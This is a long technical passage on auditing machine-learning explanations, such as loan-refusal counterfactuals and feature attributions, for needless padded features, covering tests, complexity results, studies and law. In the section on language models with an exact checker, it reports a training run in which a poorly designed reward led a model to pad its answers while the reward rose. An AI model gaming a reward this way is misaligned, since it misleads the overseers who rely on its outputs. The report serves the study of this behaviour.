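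An auditor can estimate the overshoot by repeatedly halving the range between the applicant's current income and the recommended one. For the applicant who was told to earn 20,000 more, that range is 30,000 to 50,000. The model approves her at 40,000 and at 35,000 but refuses her at 32,500. After eight queries, the auditor has narrowed the threshold to a range of less than 100. This method is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient raise only if a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. If the model approves several separate ranges of income, the method finds the edge of one of them, not necessarily the lowest.

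When several changes together raise the score more than necessary, the result depends on which one the auditor reduces first. "Had you earned 4,000 more and owed 3,000 less" gives a score of 61, one point more than necessary, and both changes are needed. The auditor could reduce the raise to 3,500 or the debt repayment to 2,000, but not both. It would be fairer to report the extra point than to say that both figures are too high.

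These tests don't detect padding when the provider has shrunk one change to make another necessary, as in the letter about earning 4,500 more and spending one more year in the job. To find the alternative, the auditor has to drop the extra year and try raises above 4,500. She soon finds that a raise of 5,000 is enough on its own.

### Random models, impossible inputs and updated models

The audit assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but some systems don't, including language models as people usually run them. For these systems, one approval after undoing a change could be luck, so the provider has to state what approval rate counts as a yes, and the auditor has to submit each combination many times. With 100 submissions, a measured rate of 90% is accurate to about 6 percentage points either way. The single-reversion test for ten changes then takes 1,000 queries,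 and the full-subset test takes 102,200. If each of the full-subset test's 1,022 combinations has a 5% chance of looking like an approval when it isn't one, an irreducible letter will produce about 51 false alarms. The auditor should retest every suspicious combination with fresh queries before accusing anyone.

Undoing one change can also produce a person who couldn't exist. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give the example of an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. Suppose a letter tells an unemployed applicant that she would have got the loan with a job and a salary of 60,000. If the auditor undoes only the job, a model that uses only salary will still approve the loan, and the job will look like padding even though she can't get the salary without it.

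The auditor should undo linked changes together, but verify each link herself, since a provider could otherwise keep a needless change in the explanation by claiming that it is linked to a necessary one. Software can identify only some of these links. Siala and colleagues' program generates constraints automatically from the conditions in a model's rules, so it can rule out a length that is both 17 and above 30, but a person would have to add the link between jobs and salaries.

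A model that the bank has updated since the decision is harder to deal with, because the audit may appear to have worked. Suppose the bank has lowered its threshold from 60 to 59. Both validity checks still match the bank's records: the original applicant scores 50 and is refused, and the applicant with the letter's two changes, earning 4,500 more and staying another year, is approved. But the raise alone gives a score of 59, which is now enough for approval, so the auditor would wrongly report the extra year as padding. The only safe solution is to query the version of the model that made the decision.

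### Checking a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, shorten sufficient reasons with a procedure that later researchers call the deletion algorithm. It starts with all the applicant's values and tests them one at a time, permanently removing a value if the remaining ones would still guarantee the decision.

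For the refused applicant, the algorithm starts with an income of 30,000, a debt of 12,000, two years in the job and no telephone. It removes the job tenure and the lack of a telephone, because her income and debt guarantee a refusal without them. It keeps the income and the debt, because neither guarantees a refusal alone. These four checks produce an irreducible reason. One pass is always enough because sufficient reasons are monotone. If a decision has several irreducible reasons, the order of the checks determines which one the algorithm finds, and it may not be the shortest.

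This resembles the single-reversion test, which checks each change in a counterfactual by querying the model about one altered applicant. But to remove a value from a sufficient reason, the auditor has to establish that every possible applicant with the remaining values would get the same decision. If 30 yes-or-no features are free to vary, there are more than a billion such applicants, and a sample could easily miss a single exception.

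Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical and arithmetical constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds a case satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exists. For each value in the reason, they ask the solver for a case that fits the rest of the reason but gets a different decision. If none exists, the value can be removed. Otherwise, the case the solver finds is a counterexample that anyone can check. This method only works if the auditor has the model itself, because a solver can't work from answers to queries.

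Someone checking an explanation for padding doesn't need a solver if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. They can also check a reason against a sample of cases. Amgoud and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of features, whatever the model. But a value that is necessary across all inputs can look unnecessary in the sample, as in their two-feature example.

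An auditor can sometimes show with a single ordinary query that a suspected entry in a reason is not padding. If changing that entry's value alone reverses the decision, every sufficient reason must include the original value, because a reason that omitted it would also fit the altered case, where the decision is different.

### How hard the checks are for different models

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Here, "fast" means that the time grows as a polynomial in the size of the model. The table combines results from Ignatiev and colleagues with the earlier theory that Bassan and colleagues summarise. The contrastive explanations in the last column don't fix the features' new values.

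| Model | Finding one irreducible sufficient reason | Finding the shortest sufficient reason | Finding the shortest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Fast | NP-hard | Fast |
| Neural network or large collection of trees | NP-hard | Harder still | NP-hard |

"Harder still" means the problem would probably remain difficult even with a perfect solver for NP problems. An auditor looking for padding can ignore that column, because an explanation can be irreducible without being the shortest.

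A provider could relax the guarantee and ask for a reason that fixes the decision with a probability of, say, 95%, but this helps less than one might expect because adding a value to such a reason can lower the probability. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with low incomes unless they are under 25 and have a student account. Learning that a low-income applicant is 22 makes a refusal less certain. Because monotonicity fails, greedy removal is no longer reliable. Finding an irreducible reason of this kind is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

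Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears for global reasons, which average over everyone instead of explaining one person's decision. Greedy removal then works for every probability threshold. On a fixed dataset, it is fast for any model that predicts quickly, including neural networks. This would help an auditor find out which features a lender's model needs in general, but it can't show whether one applicant's letter is padded.

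NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary models may be much easier to check. Ignatiev and colleagues tested collections of small trees, with 50 trees for each possible outcome. On four of their five datasets, checking whether an explanation held for every possible input took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average, and removing needless features took at most 0.33 seconds. On the German credit data, which has the most features, the averages were 1.33 and 1.89 seconds, still fast enough for a bank to run both steps for every letter it sends.

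### What formal checks have found

Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check explanations from LIME and Anchor, a program that looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. They called an explanation optimistic if some possible input fitted it but got a different decision, pessimistic if it held for every possible input but contained needless features, and realistic if it held for every possible input and had no needless features. These appear in the table as wrong, redundant and exact.

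| Dataset | LIME: wrong | LIME: redundant | LIME: exact | Anchor: wrong | Anchor: redundant | Anchor: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

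Most of these explanations were too short, so an auditor who looked only for unnecessary features would miss the more common fault. On the German credit data, Anchor's explanations had 2.2 features on average, whereas the irreducible reasons that the solver derived from them had 9. In another example, Anchor's explanation for why a model classed a pit viper as a reptile listed four features, including that it has no hair and gives no milk. A toad in the same dataset matches all four, but the model classes it as an amphibian. The corrected reason has six features.

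The redundant column also understates how often correct explanations were padded. On the German credit data, only 14.7% of LIME's explanations held everywhere, and nearly all of those contained a needless feature. Among the explanations that held everywhere on the other datasets, about 73% contained a needless feature on COMPAS and about 20% on Adult. The researchers had set the number of features LIME listed to the size of an irreducible reason they had already found, so LIME might have done worse with a freer choice of length.

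"Wrong" is a harsh word for some of these results. Neither program guarantees that its explanations hold for every conceivable input, and some of the counterexamples may describe people who could never exist. But a provider who presents the explanations as guaranteed would be making a false statement.

#### Conditions in decision trees

The path to a decision in a decision tree can be read as an explanation, but it often contains needless conditions. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant has a telephone and then, on both branches, refuses anyone who earns less than 35,000. The telephone affects the outcome only for people who earn more. For someone who earns 30,000 and has no telephone, the path reads "no telephone, income below 35,000", although the income alone was enough for a refusal.

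Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, looked for paths with needless features in trees that two programs, IAI and ITI, had trained on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained a needless feature. Removing the needless features took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. In one deep tree, trained on thyroid data, a path was 40 steps long, while the irreducible reasons for the same result had five or six features. Part of that reduction comes from paths that test the same feature several times.

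The newer measurements by Siala and colleagues cover scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. They counted a condition as redundant if deleting it would not change the behavior of the whole set of rules. Some conditions are redundant because the rest of the rule implies them. For example, if only adults earn salaries, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need "over 10 years old". Others are redundant because deleting them would only extend the rule to cases that other rules already decide the same way.

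They trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, but the analysis of 21 ran out of time. The remaining 175 all contained conditions of the second kind, which made up an average of 33% of their conditions. With IAI, which searches for an optimal tree instead of growing one greedily, 135 of 177 trees had such conditions, at an average of 10%. These figures count conditions that could be removed individually, but it might not be possible to remove them all together. They also aren't comparable with the earlier percentages, which count paths.

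Both studies concern decision trees that nobody had tampered with. A bank that copied the tree's path into its letters would pad many of those letters by default, though it could avoid this with a fraction of a second of computation per tree.

### Language models with an exact checker

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn to leave unnecessary details out of their explanations. In its task, nine rules decide whether an AI agent may carry out a request, such as sending a file to an outside address. Each request has ten features, and there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to list every irreducible sufficient reason for every decision, so every answer can be scored exactly. Blocked requests contain an average of 3.55 distractors, which are details that look risky but belong to none of those reasons.

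The language model sees a request and the decision but not the rules. In each of 30 turns, it can either submit an altered request and see the decision, or ask a checker whether a set of features is sufficient. It then gives its answer. The results for 64 requests follow. An answer is "padded" if it was sufficient but not irreducible, and "incomplete" if it was not sufficient.

| Method | Irreducible | Padded | Incomplete |
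|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion algorithm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained on the deletion algorithm | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to shorten its answer | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| Changing one feature at a time | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Altering requests at random | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Small model without training | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The method of changing one feature at a time used only ordinary queries and reported each feature whose change alone reversed the decision. Its explanations were never padded, because such features belong to every sufficient reason, but they were incomplete almost half the time. If two rules each block a request for unrelated reasons, no single change reverses the decision, and the method reports nothing.

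On a larger set of 120 requests, Haiku gave an irreducible reason 58% of the time with the tools alone. One added sentence told it to remove any feature that could be dropped without changing the decision, and this raised the rate to 75%. The same sentence raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 16% to 43%. It made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 5, which scored about 50% mainly because it often replied in the wrong format. When Sonnet used the correct format, it was right more than 90% of the time.

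The small model, Qwen3-4B, had learned from 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm. On three unseen public sets of rules, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were irreducible, so nearly half were padded. Haiku, with the shortening instruction, got all 47 of those cases right. The trained model had learned a routine suited to ten features and made ten checks even on rules with three.

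The study also shows how a badly designed reward can lead to padding. The researchers trained a model by trial and error, at first with a reward that gave more weight to sufficiency and to covering the relevant features than to irreducibility. Within 25 steps, the share of irreducible answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average surplus rose from 0.5 features to 2, while the reward rose slightly. The checker made no mistakes, but adding a feature increased the reward more than it reduced it. With a corrected reward that penalized surplus features, accuracy on new cases was 56%, compared with 53% before the training, a difference that could easily be chance.

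An auditor who has such a checker doesn't need a language model, because the deletion algorithm gives a perfect answer in ten checks. The results matter more for people who rely on a model's own account of a decision. They suggest asking explicitly for a shorter answer and not assuming that good performance on familiar rules will carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the main test used only one set of rules, which the researchers wrote, and the method works only where a program can list every possible input.

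### Testing a feature attribution

Several tests can each settle part of the question of whether a row in a feature attribution is padding. No single test settles all of it, because the answer depends on whether the list is meant to describe the model or a particular decision.

The easiest test is to vary the feature and see whether any output changes. The auditor takes a range of applicants, changes whether each one has a telephone, and compares the results. A single difference proves that the model uses the feature, but finding none doesn't prove that the model ignores it. If telephones affect one applicant in a hundred, she needs about 300 random applicants for a 95% chance of including one who is affected. She should compare scores instead of decisions if the bank will show them, since a small effect on the score may never change a decision. This test catches a non-zero contribution for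 a feature the model ignores, but not a row that is irrelevant to the decision, like the refused applicant's years in the job.

That requires the auditor to decide formally whether the feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one irreducible sufficient reason. Running the deletion algorithm once isn't enough, because a feature missing from one reason may appear in another. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) gives a fast method for decision trees. Izza and colleagues give another explanation of why relevance is easy to decide for trees. A tree has at most one irreducible contrastive explanation for each path to a different decision, so a program can list them all, and a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one of them. But relevance is yes-or-no, and *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* warns that a large number of features may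 be relevant, in which case the test can't rank them. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain each feature would give a ranking, but that is hard even for trees.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME rankings with formal explanations for a model that detects attacks on computer networks. The comparison ranked all features in the formal explanation joint first and all others below them. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, SHAP scored 0.39 and LIME 0.37. These low scores don't prove that the features SHAP and LIME ranked highest were irrelevant, because a feature missing from one irreducible formal explanation may belong to another.

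An auditor could also measure how concentrated the scores are. One way is to turn each score into a share of the total, ignoring signs, and divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. The result, called the effective number of features, is 1 if one feature contributes everything and n if n features contribute equally. The bank's attribution of −16, −4 and −2 gives about 1.8. If the bank splits income into five columns of −3.2 each, the figure rises to 6.8, although the decision is the same. A refusal with seven separate causes of those sizes would also give 6.8, so concentration can't distinguish a padded list from a complicated decision. It also misses the crudest padding, rows with a score of zero, because they don't change the figure. Sengupta and colleagues describe sparsity, the related practice of favoring explanations with few features, as a proxy that gives no principled way of judging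 whether an explanation is reliable.

#### Predicting the model's output from the top rows

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe AXE, a test they first published in 2025. It checks whether an attribution's top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's decision. For each person, AXE takes the n highest-ranked features, finds the people in the dataset who are most similar on those features alone, and predicts that the model made the same decision for this person as for most of them. The score is the share of correct predictions.

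AXE was tested on models that decide by race or gender but behave differently on artificial inputs, so that SHAP or LIME attributes their decisions to an irrelevant feature. In all ten tests, AXE scored explanations naming the true feature higher than those naming the irrelevant one. For one model trained on the German credit data, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. Two older metrics, which alter features and measure how much the output changes, chose wrongly in three and seven of the ten tests because they rely on the artificial inputs that the model was built to exploit. A dishonest provider could try the same trick on the single-reversion test by making its model reject the unusual combinations that come from undoing one change.

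AXE is less useful against padding. The published tests set n to 1, so padding below the first row would not have affected the result. A higher n covers more rows, but the auditor has to choose it. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature, an attribution that credits only the copy will score as well as one that credits the original.

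#### Removing a duplicate

Sengupta and colleagues deal with that case by turning their requirement for duplicate features into a score. The reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between the original explanation with the duplicate's row deleted and the explanation recomputed without the duplicate. In the earlier example of a model that reads a feature but not its copy, conditional filling gives each of them 0.25. Deleting the copy's row leaves the original feature at 0.25, while recomputing without the copy gives it 0.5, so Δ is 0.25 and the reliability score is 0.8. Independent filling gives the original feature 0.5 both times, so Δ is 0 and the explanation gets the maximum score of 1.

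The score depends on the units. A discrepancy of 4 points on the bank's scale gives 0.2, but if the bank divided all its scores by 100, the same discrepancy would give 0.96. The auditor also has to know which features duplicate each other. The test covers only duplicates, so an attribution with fifty rows of zeros for unrelated features would get a perfect score.

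## Auditing when access to the model is limited

The tests described so far require the bank to answer an auditor's queries. Many banks would prefer not to, because their models are valuable and even honest explanations reveal part of how they work. Martens and colleagues point out that if a bank tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have been enough, competitors can learn one of its cutoffs. An auditor may therefore have only the bank's description of its procedure, or the letters it sent to people it refused. Most research on audits with such limited access concerns other kinds of manipulation, so only some of the results apply to padding.

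### When the provider discloses its procedure

Hinns and colleagues studied how well an auditor can catch a provider that cherry-picks counterfactuals. Their definition starts from every explanation the provider could have given. Write F for its models, 𝒜 for its explanation programs, and A_f(x) for what program A returns for model f and person x. The candidates are

E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in 𝒜 }

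The provider's criterion gives each candidate a score, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so the candidates form a strict ranking. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the top-ranked one.

Their example is the 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The table ranks her five counterfactuals by number of changes, then by straight-line distance after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1.

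| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Changes | Rank | Distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1st | 1.04 | 2nd |
| 2 | 30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2nd | 1.50 | 4th |
| 3 | 26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3rd | 1.02 | 1st |
| 4 | 35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4th | 1.47 | 3rd |
| 5 | 30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5th | 1.80 | 5th |

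Suppose the lender's criterion is the fewest changes. He should then report explanation 1, but it changes gender, and he doesn't want to admit that gender matters. If he reports explanation 3 and tells the auditor that he ranks explanations by distance, he appears to have followed his own rule. Distance is a reasonable criterion, and the auditor can't tell from this one case that he chose it after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

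Explanation 5 is explanation 2 padded with a change of gender. A needless change increases both the number of changes and any distance that grows with each change, so by either criterion a padded explanation ranks below the same explanation without the padding.

But this only works if the shorter version is among the candidates. If the lender's program never finds it, the padded one can rank first. The lender could also choose a criterion that rewards the extra change. Suppose it says it prefers explanations that would make the applicant resemble customers it has approved, nearly all of whom have telephones. A letter that suggests a raise and a telephone then ranks above one that suggests only the raise. Researchers commonly use this criterion, which they call plausibility, so an auditor would struggle to show that it was a pretext.

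An auditor with query access can avoid this argument, because irreducibility doesn't depend on the provider's criterion. Padding should be much easier to rule out than cherry-picking, at least for short letters. If a letter lists five changes, she only has to test the 30 smaller combinations of them, whereas ruling out cherry-picking would mean comparing the explanation with everything the provider's procedure could have produced.

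#### Rerunning the provider's code

Hinns and colleagues tested an audit with full disclosure on the Adult data, using a random forest to predict high incomes. The provider explained its predictions with DiCE's random mode, which replaces one feature at a time with values from other people in the data, then two at a time, and so on, until the prediction changes. The provider used ten random seeds to generate ten candidate explanations per person, and secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

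Rerunning the code for ten people contradicted the provider's claim to report the closest candidate, because some of the explanations weren't the closest. When the provider instead claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, checking the same ten people found no problem, because many candidates tied for the fewest. A check of 100 people found eight whose explanation had more changes than the best candidate.

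If the deception affects 8% of people, a random sample of ten would include none of those affected about 43% of the time. An auditor would need to sample about 36 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

These experiments concern hidden sensitive features, and none of the explanations was deliberately padded. Still, rerunning the code should work well against padding that someone adds by hand. If a marketing department adds a telephone to the program's output, the auditor's rerun will produce a letter without one. Rerunning won't expose needless changes that the program itself leaves in, because the new output will contain them too.

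### When some of the procedure is missing

Often the auditor has the code but not the random seeds, so she can't reproduce a particular letter. She might instead check whether the provider's letters contain more changes on average than her own runs produce, which would look suspicious.

Hinns and colleagues found that such comparisons are unreliable because the results depend on random seeds. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the counterfactual program's seed 50 times. Each time, they ran the program once with all features and once without the sensitive ones, for a total of 200 runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the run that hid the sensitive features used fewer changes on average. This can happen because DiCE's random mode stops at the first answer that works, and removing some features can steer it away from useless changes. Distance and plausibility were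 no more reliable as warning signs. The counterfactual program's seed mattered more than the model's, and the choice of DiCE search method mattered more than either.

A provider that added one change to every letter would raise its average by one, which might stand out more than the effect of hiding gender, though the experiments didn't test this. A provider padding for money could also be more selective. In the advertising simulation by Greene and colleagues, only 26 of the 41 refusals lacked an expensive feature, so adding one change to each of those would have raised the average for refusals by about 0.6. An auditor would have more trouble detecting this smaller increase, since results already vary between runs.

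### When the auditor sees only decisions and explanations

Refused applicants could pool their letters, perhaps with a journalist's help, without knowing anything about the model or the program. Hinns and colleagues prove that the applicants cannot then detect cherry-picking if any model and any program are allowed, because any explanation could be the honest output of some model and program.

Knowing even a little about the model can help an auditor spot contradictions. Suppose a lender says its model is linear, but its letters imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. No linear model of income and gender behaves like that, so either the letters or the claim must be wrong. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used simple linear scorecards, although no law requires them to.

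Pooled cases can sometimes prove padding as well. Suppose the bank had told the refused applicant that she needed 6,000 more income and a telephone. With the raise alone, she would earn 36,000, owe 12,000 and have two years in her job. The bank approved another applicant without a telephone who earns 36,000, owes 13,000 and has one year in his job. If the score never falls when someone owes less or has been in a job longer, the raise alone would have been enough for her, because she would be at least as well placed as he is in every respect.

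This requires a suitable person in the pool and a letter that specifies a larger change than the rejected applicant needs to reach the threshold. The bank's letter specified 5,000, which brings her exactly to the threshold. Only an approved applicant with no telephone and exactly the income, debt and job tenure she would then have could prove that the telephone is unnecessary. Several explanations of one decision are easier to use, since the auditor can check whether one contains another.

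#### How many cases an auditor needs

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much pooled data an auditor needs to check whether explanations are accurate. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. Anchor's rule, for example, is that everyone in the region gets the same decision. LIME and gradients also fit this description, at least approximately, but SHAP doesn't, because nobody has specified which region a SHAP explanation covers. Counterfactuals describe single altered cases, so the results don't directly cover the bank's letters either.

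The auditor receives the decisions and explanations for n random people and can't choose the cases. She counts an explanation as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the people in its region, and she wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. She accepts a small relative error ε₁ in γ and a small error ε₂ in her estimate. The larger of these two errors is ε, and λ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

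Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, some model and set of explanations will mislead her at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem assumes that γ is below 1/3, that both tolerances are below 1/48, that λ is smaller than ε₂², and that the data aren't concentrated on a few exact cases.

The number of cases an auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With the constants from the paper's proof and tolerances of 1%, she needs more than about 12,800 cases if that region holds a millionth of the population, and more than about 7.4 million if it holds a billionth. The paper also describes an auditor who succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ by setting some people aside and checking their explanations against everyone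 else who falls in their regions, so small regions are the main obstacle.

The region an explanation covers can be very small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data in which any linear explanation with a ball-shaped region either is wrong on at least a sixth of that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. For 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They chose the data to be difficult, and they accept that Anchor's rules can be auditable on ordinary tables with few features.

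These results concern accuracy. A padded rule can be perfectly accurate, but padding makes its accuracy harder to check. Suppose a lender explains a refusal by "income below 32,000 and debt above 10,000", then adds "no telephone", which applies to one applicant in 20. If having a telephone is unrelated to income and debt, the longer rule covers a twentieth as many applicants, and an auditor needs roughly 15 to 20 times as many cases to check it. A provider with something to hide would benefit from the padding even if nobody read the extra condition.

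The auditor can use the pooled data to check that condition directly, by looking for people who have telephones but meet the other two conditions. If the lender approved any of them, the third condition is needed for the rule to hold without exceptions. If it refused all of, say, 60 such people drawn at random, she can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 5% of that group. That is good evidence that the condition is unnecessary for most applicants, though a rare approval could still make it necessary for a rule without exceptions.

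#### Building a stand-in for the model

An auditor can also train her own model on the provider's decisions and compare its explanations with the provider's. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos tried this early on in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020), using neural networks that classified film reviews and scientific abstracts. A standard method scored each word's contribution to the result. To imitate a dishonest provider, the researchers set the scores of certain words to zero or multiplied every score by a random factor.

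They then trained 35 stand-in models of varying designs on the reported decisions and explained those models with the same method. They considered the provider suspicious if its scores were further from the average than the stand-ins' usually were. This test reliably detected even small omissions, but it detected random distortion in all cases only when scores could be off by up to 80% in either direction.

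With examples labeled as honest or deceptive, they could instead train a detector directly. Its accuracy exceeded 90% for strong alterations but rarely passed 60% for very slight ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Schneider and colleagues explicitly excluded invented features, the kind of alteration closest to padding. Their method would probably catch a large false score for an irrelevant word, since the stand-ins would give that word little weight. It wouldn't catch a row that correctly lists a feature's contribution as zero, because the stand-ins would also give that feature no weight.

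Small additions should be the hardest to find because the method squares each discrepancy. One false score of 4 counts for 16, while four false scores of 1 count for 4 in total. Schneider and colleagues likewise say that omissions are harder to notice when they affect many minor features than when they affect one major feature.

For a counterfactual, the auditor could run the single-reversion test on the stand-in. But counterfactuals usually lie close to the threshold, where a stand-in is most likely to differ from the real model. If the stand-in approves the application with the raise but without the telephone, the auditor has good reason to ask the bank to run the same case, but the result is weak evidence on its own.

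Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors such access.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because detection is so limited, Hinns and colleagues favor prevention. They want providers to publish their settings, random seeds and computing budget. The budget should be a number of model evaluations rather than a time limit, since a faster computer would search further in the same time. If a program needs randomness, a policy should determine the seeds so that the provider can't try many and keep the one it likes. They also want industries, such as banking, to agree on standard criteria and methods.

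Reproducible runs show that the published procedure could have produced a letter, but the provider may still have tried other procedures first and dropped the ones with inconvenient results. Agreeing on a standard before anyone sees the results makes this selection harder.

A standard would have to include a step that removes needless changes, or it would just make padding consistent across lenders. If it prescribed only DiCE's random mode, lenders could comply and still send letters listing changes that applicants don't need to make.

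#### Proving that the procedure was followed

Rerunning a published procedure normally requires access to the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to avoid this requirement. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights (its internal numbers). Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later substitute different weights that match it. The bank also fixes the settings of the explanation method, including the length of the explanation.

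For each decision, the bank then sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof along with the explanation. Her computer can check the proof to confirm that the bank ran the stated method on the committed model, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. This would also help when the bank updates its model, because each proof ties its explanation to one version.

Yadav and colleagues built this for LIME. Since LIME's results depend on random samples, a bank could normally rerun it with new seeds until it got an answer it liked. In their system, the random draws depend on two secret numbers, one that the bank commits to at the start and one that the applicant sends with her request, so neither side controls the draws. To save time, the proof only shows that the reported solution for LIME's linear model is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating the fitting.

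The system worked on three datasets, including Adult and German credit. With 300 random variations per case and five features per explanation, generating a proof for a neural network took at most about a minute and a half. Checking the proof took about 0.12 seconds, and its size was about 13 kilobytes. A more elaborate version, which first looks for the nearest case with a different decision, took almost five minutes per proof. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, so proofs for larger models would presumably take much longer.

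Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't protect applicants if the bank trained its model to produce innocent-looking explanations. It also doesn't protect them from padding built into the explanation procedure. If the bank commits to listing five features and only two are relevant to a refusal, the applicant gets three irrelevant entries and a valid proof. On the German credit data, the bank could commit to listing all 20 features. The proof does prevent the bank from secretly using a longer list for some people than for others, or from adding a feature such as "telephone" afterwards.

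The same technique could prove that a counterfactual is irreducible. The bank would prove that every smaller subset of the changes leads to a refusal, and nobody outside would need access to the model. For a counterfactual with eight changes, the full-subset test needs 254 queries, plus two to check validity. The existing proofs cover 300 model evaluations per explanation, so the amount of computation might be similar for models of this size. Yadav and colleagues did not build such a proof, but for this purpose it seems more useful than a proof that LIME ran correctly.

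### Legal rules on the number and clarity of reasons

In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but it doesn't set a number.

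*Regulation B*, from the training firm Bankers Compliance, generally tells lenders to list every reason, while noting that they may stop at four. According to the firm's *Adverse Action Notices*, a few lenders still believe that they aren't allowed to give more than four.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a firmer limit on the key factors that accompany a credit score, allowing at most four, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. But these factors explain the score, and a factor can lower it without affecting the lender's decision.

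Neither rule requires irreducibility. They discourage a list of 100 features but allow a short list with an unnecessary entry. The refused applicant's bank could cite her income, her debt and her short time in the job. All three lowered her score, but the first two were enough to guarantee the refusal.

A limit of four can also cut an explanation too short. On the German credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues derived irreducible reasons from Anchor's explanations, and these reasons had nine features on average. A lender that gave only four of the nine might well satisfy the rules, but its explanation would no longer guarantee the result.

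#### The European Union

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice largely settled whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit was good.

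The court held that people subject to such automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must give relevant information concisely and intelligibly. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is describing every step of the process. The court added that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

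A list of 100 features would probably fail the requirement to be concise. The letter about the telephone is harder to challenge because it is short and easy to read. An applicant would have to argue that a change with no effect isn't relevant information. That seems a good argument, but the court didn't consider padding or set a test for minimality.

Parts of the ruling even support longer explanations, because people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The bank that refused the applicant used her years in the job to calculate her score, so it may have to mention them even though they are irrelevant to the refusal. It could list the data it used in one sentence and give the reasons for its decision in another.

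Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The article doesn't require the explanation to be irreducible either. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, so an auditor should check whether the article applies yet before relying on it.

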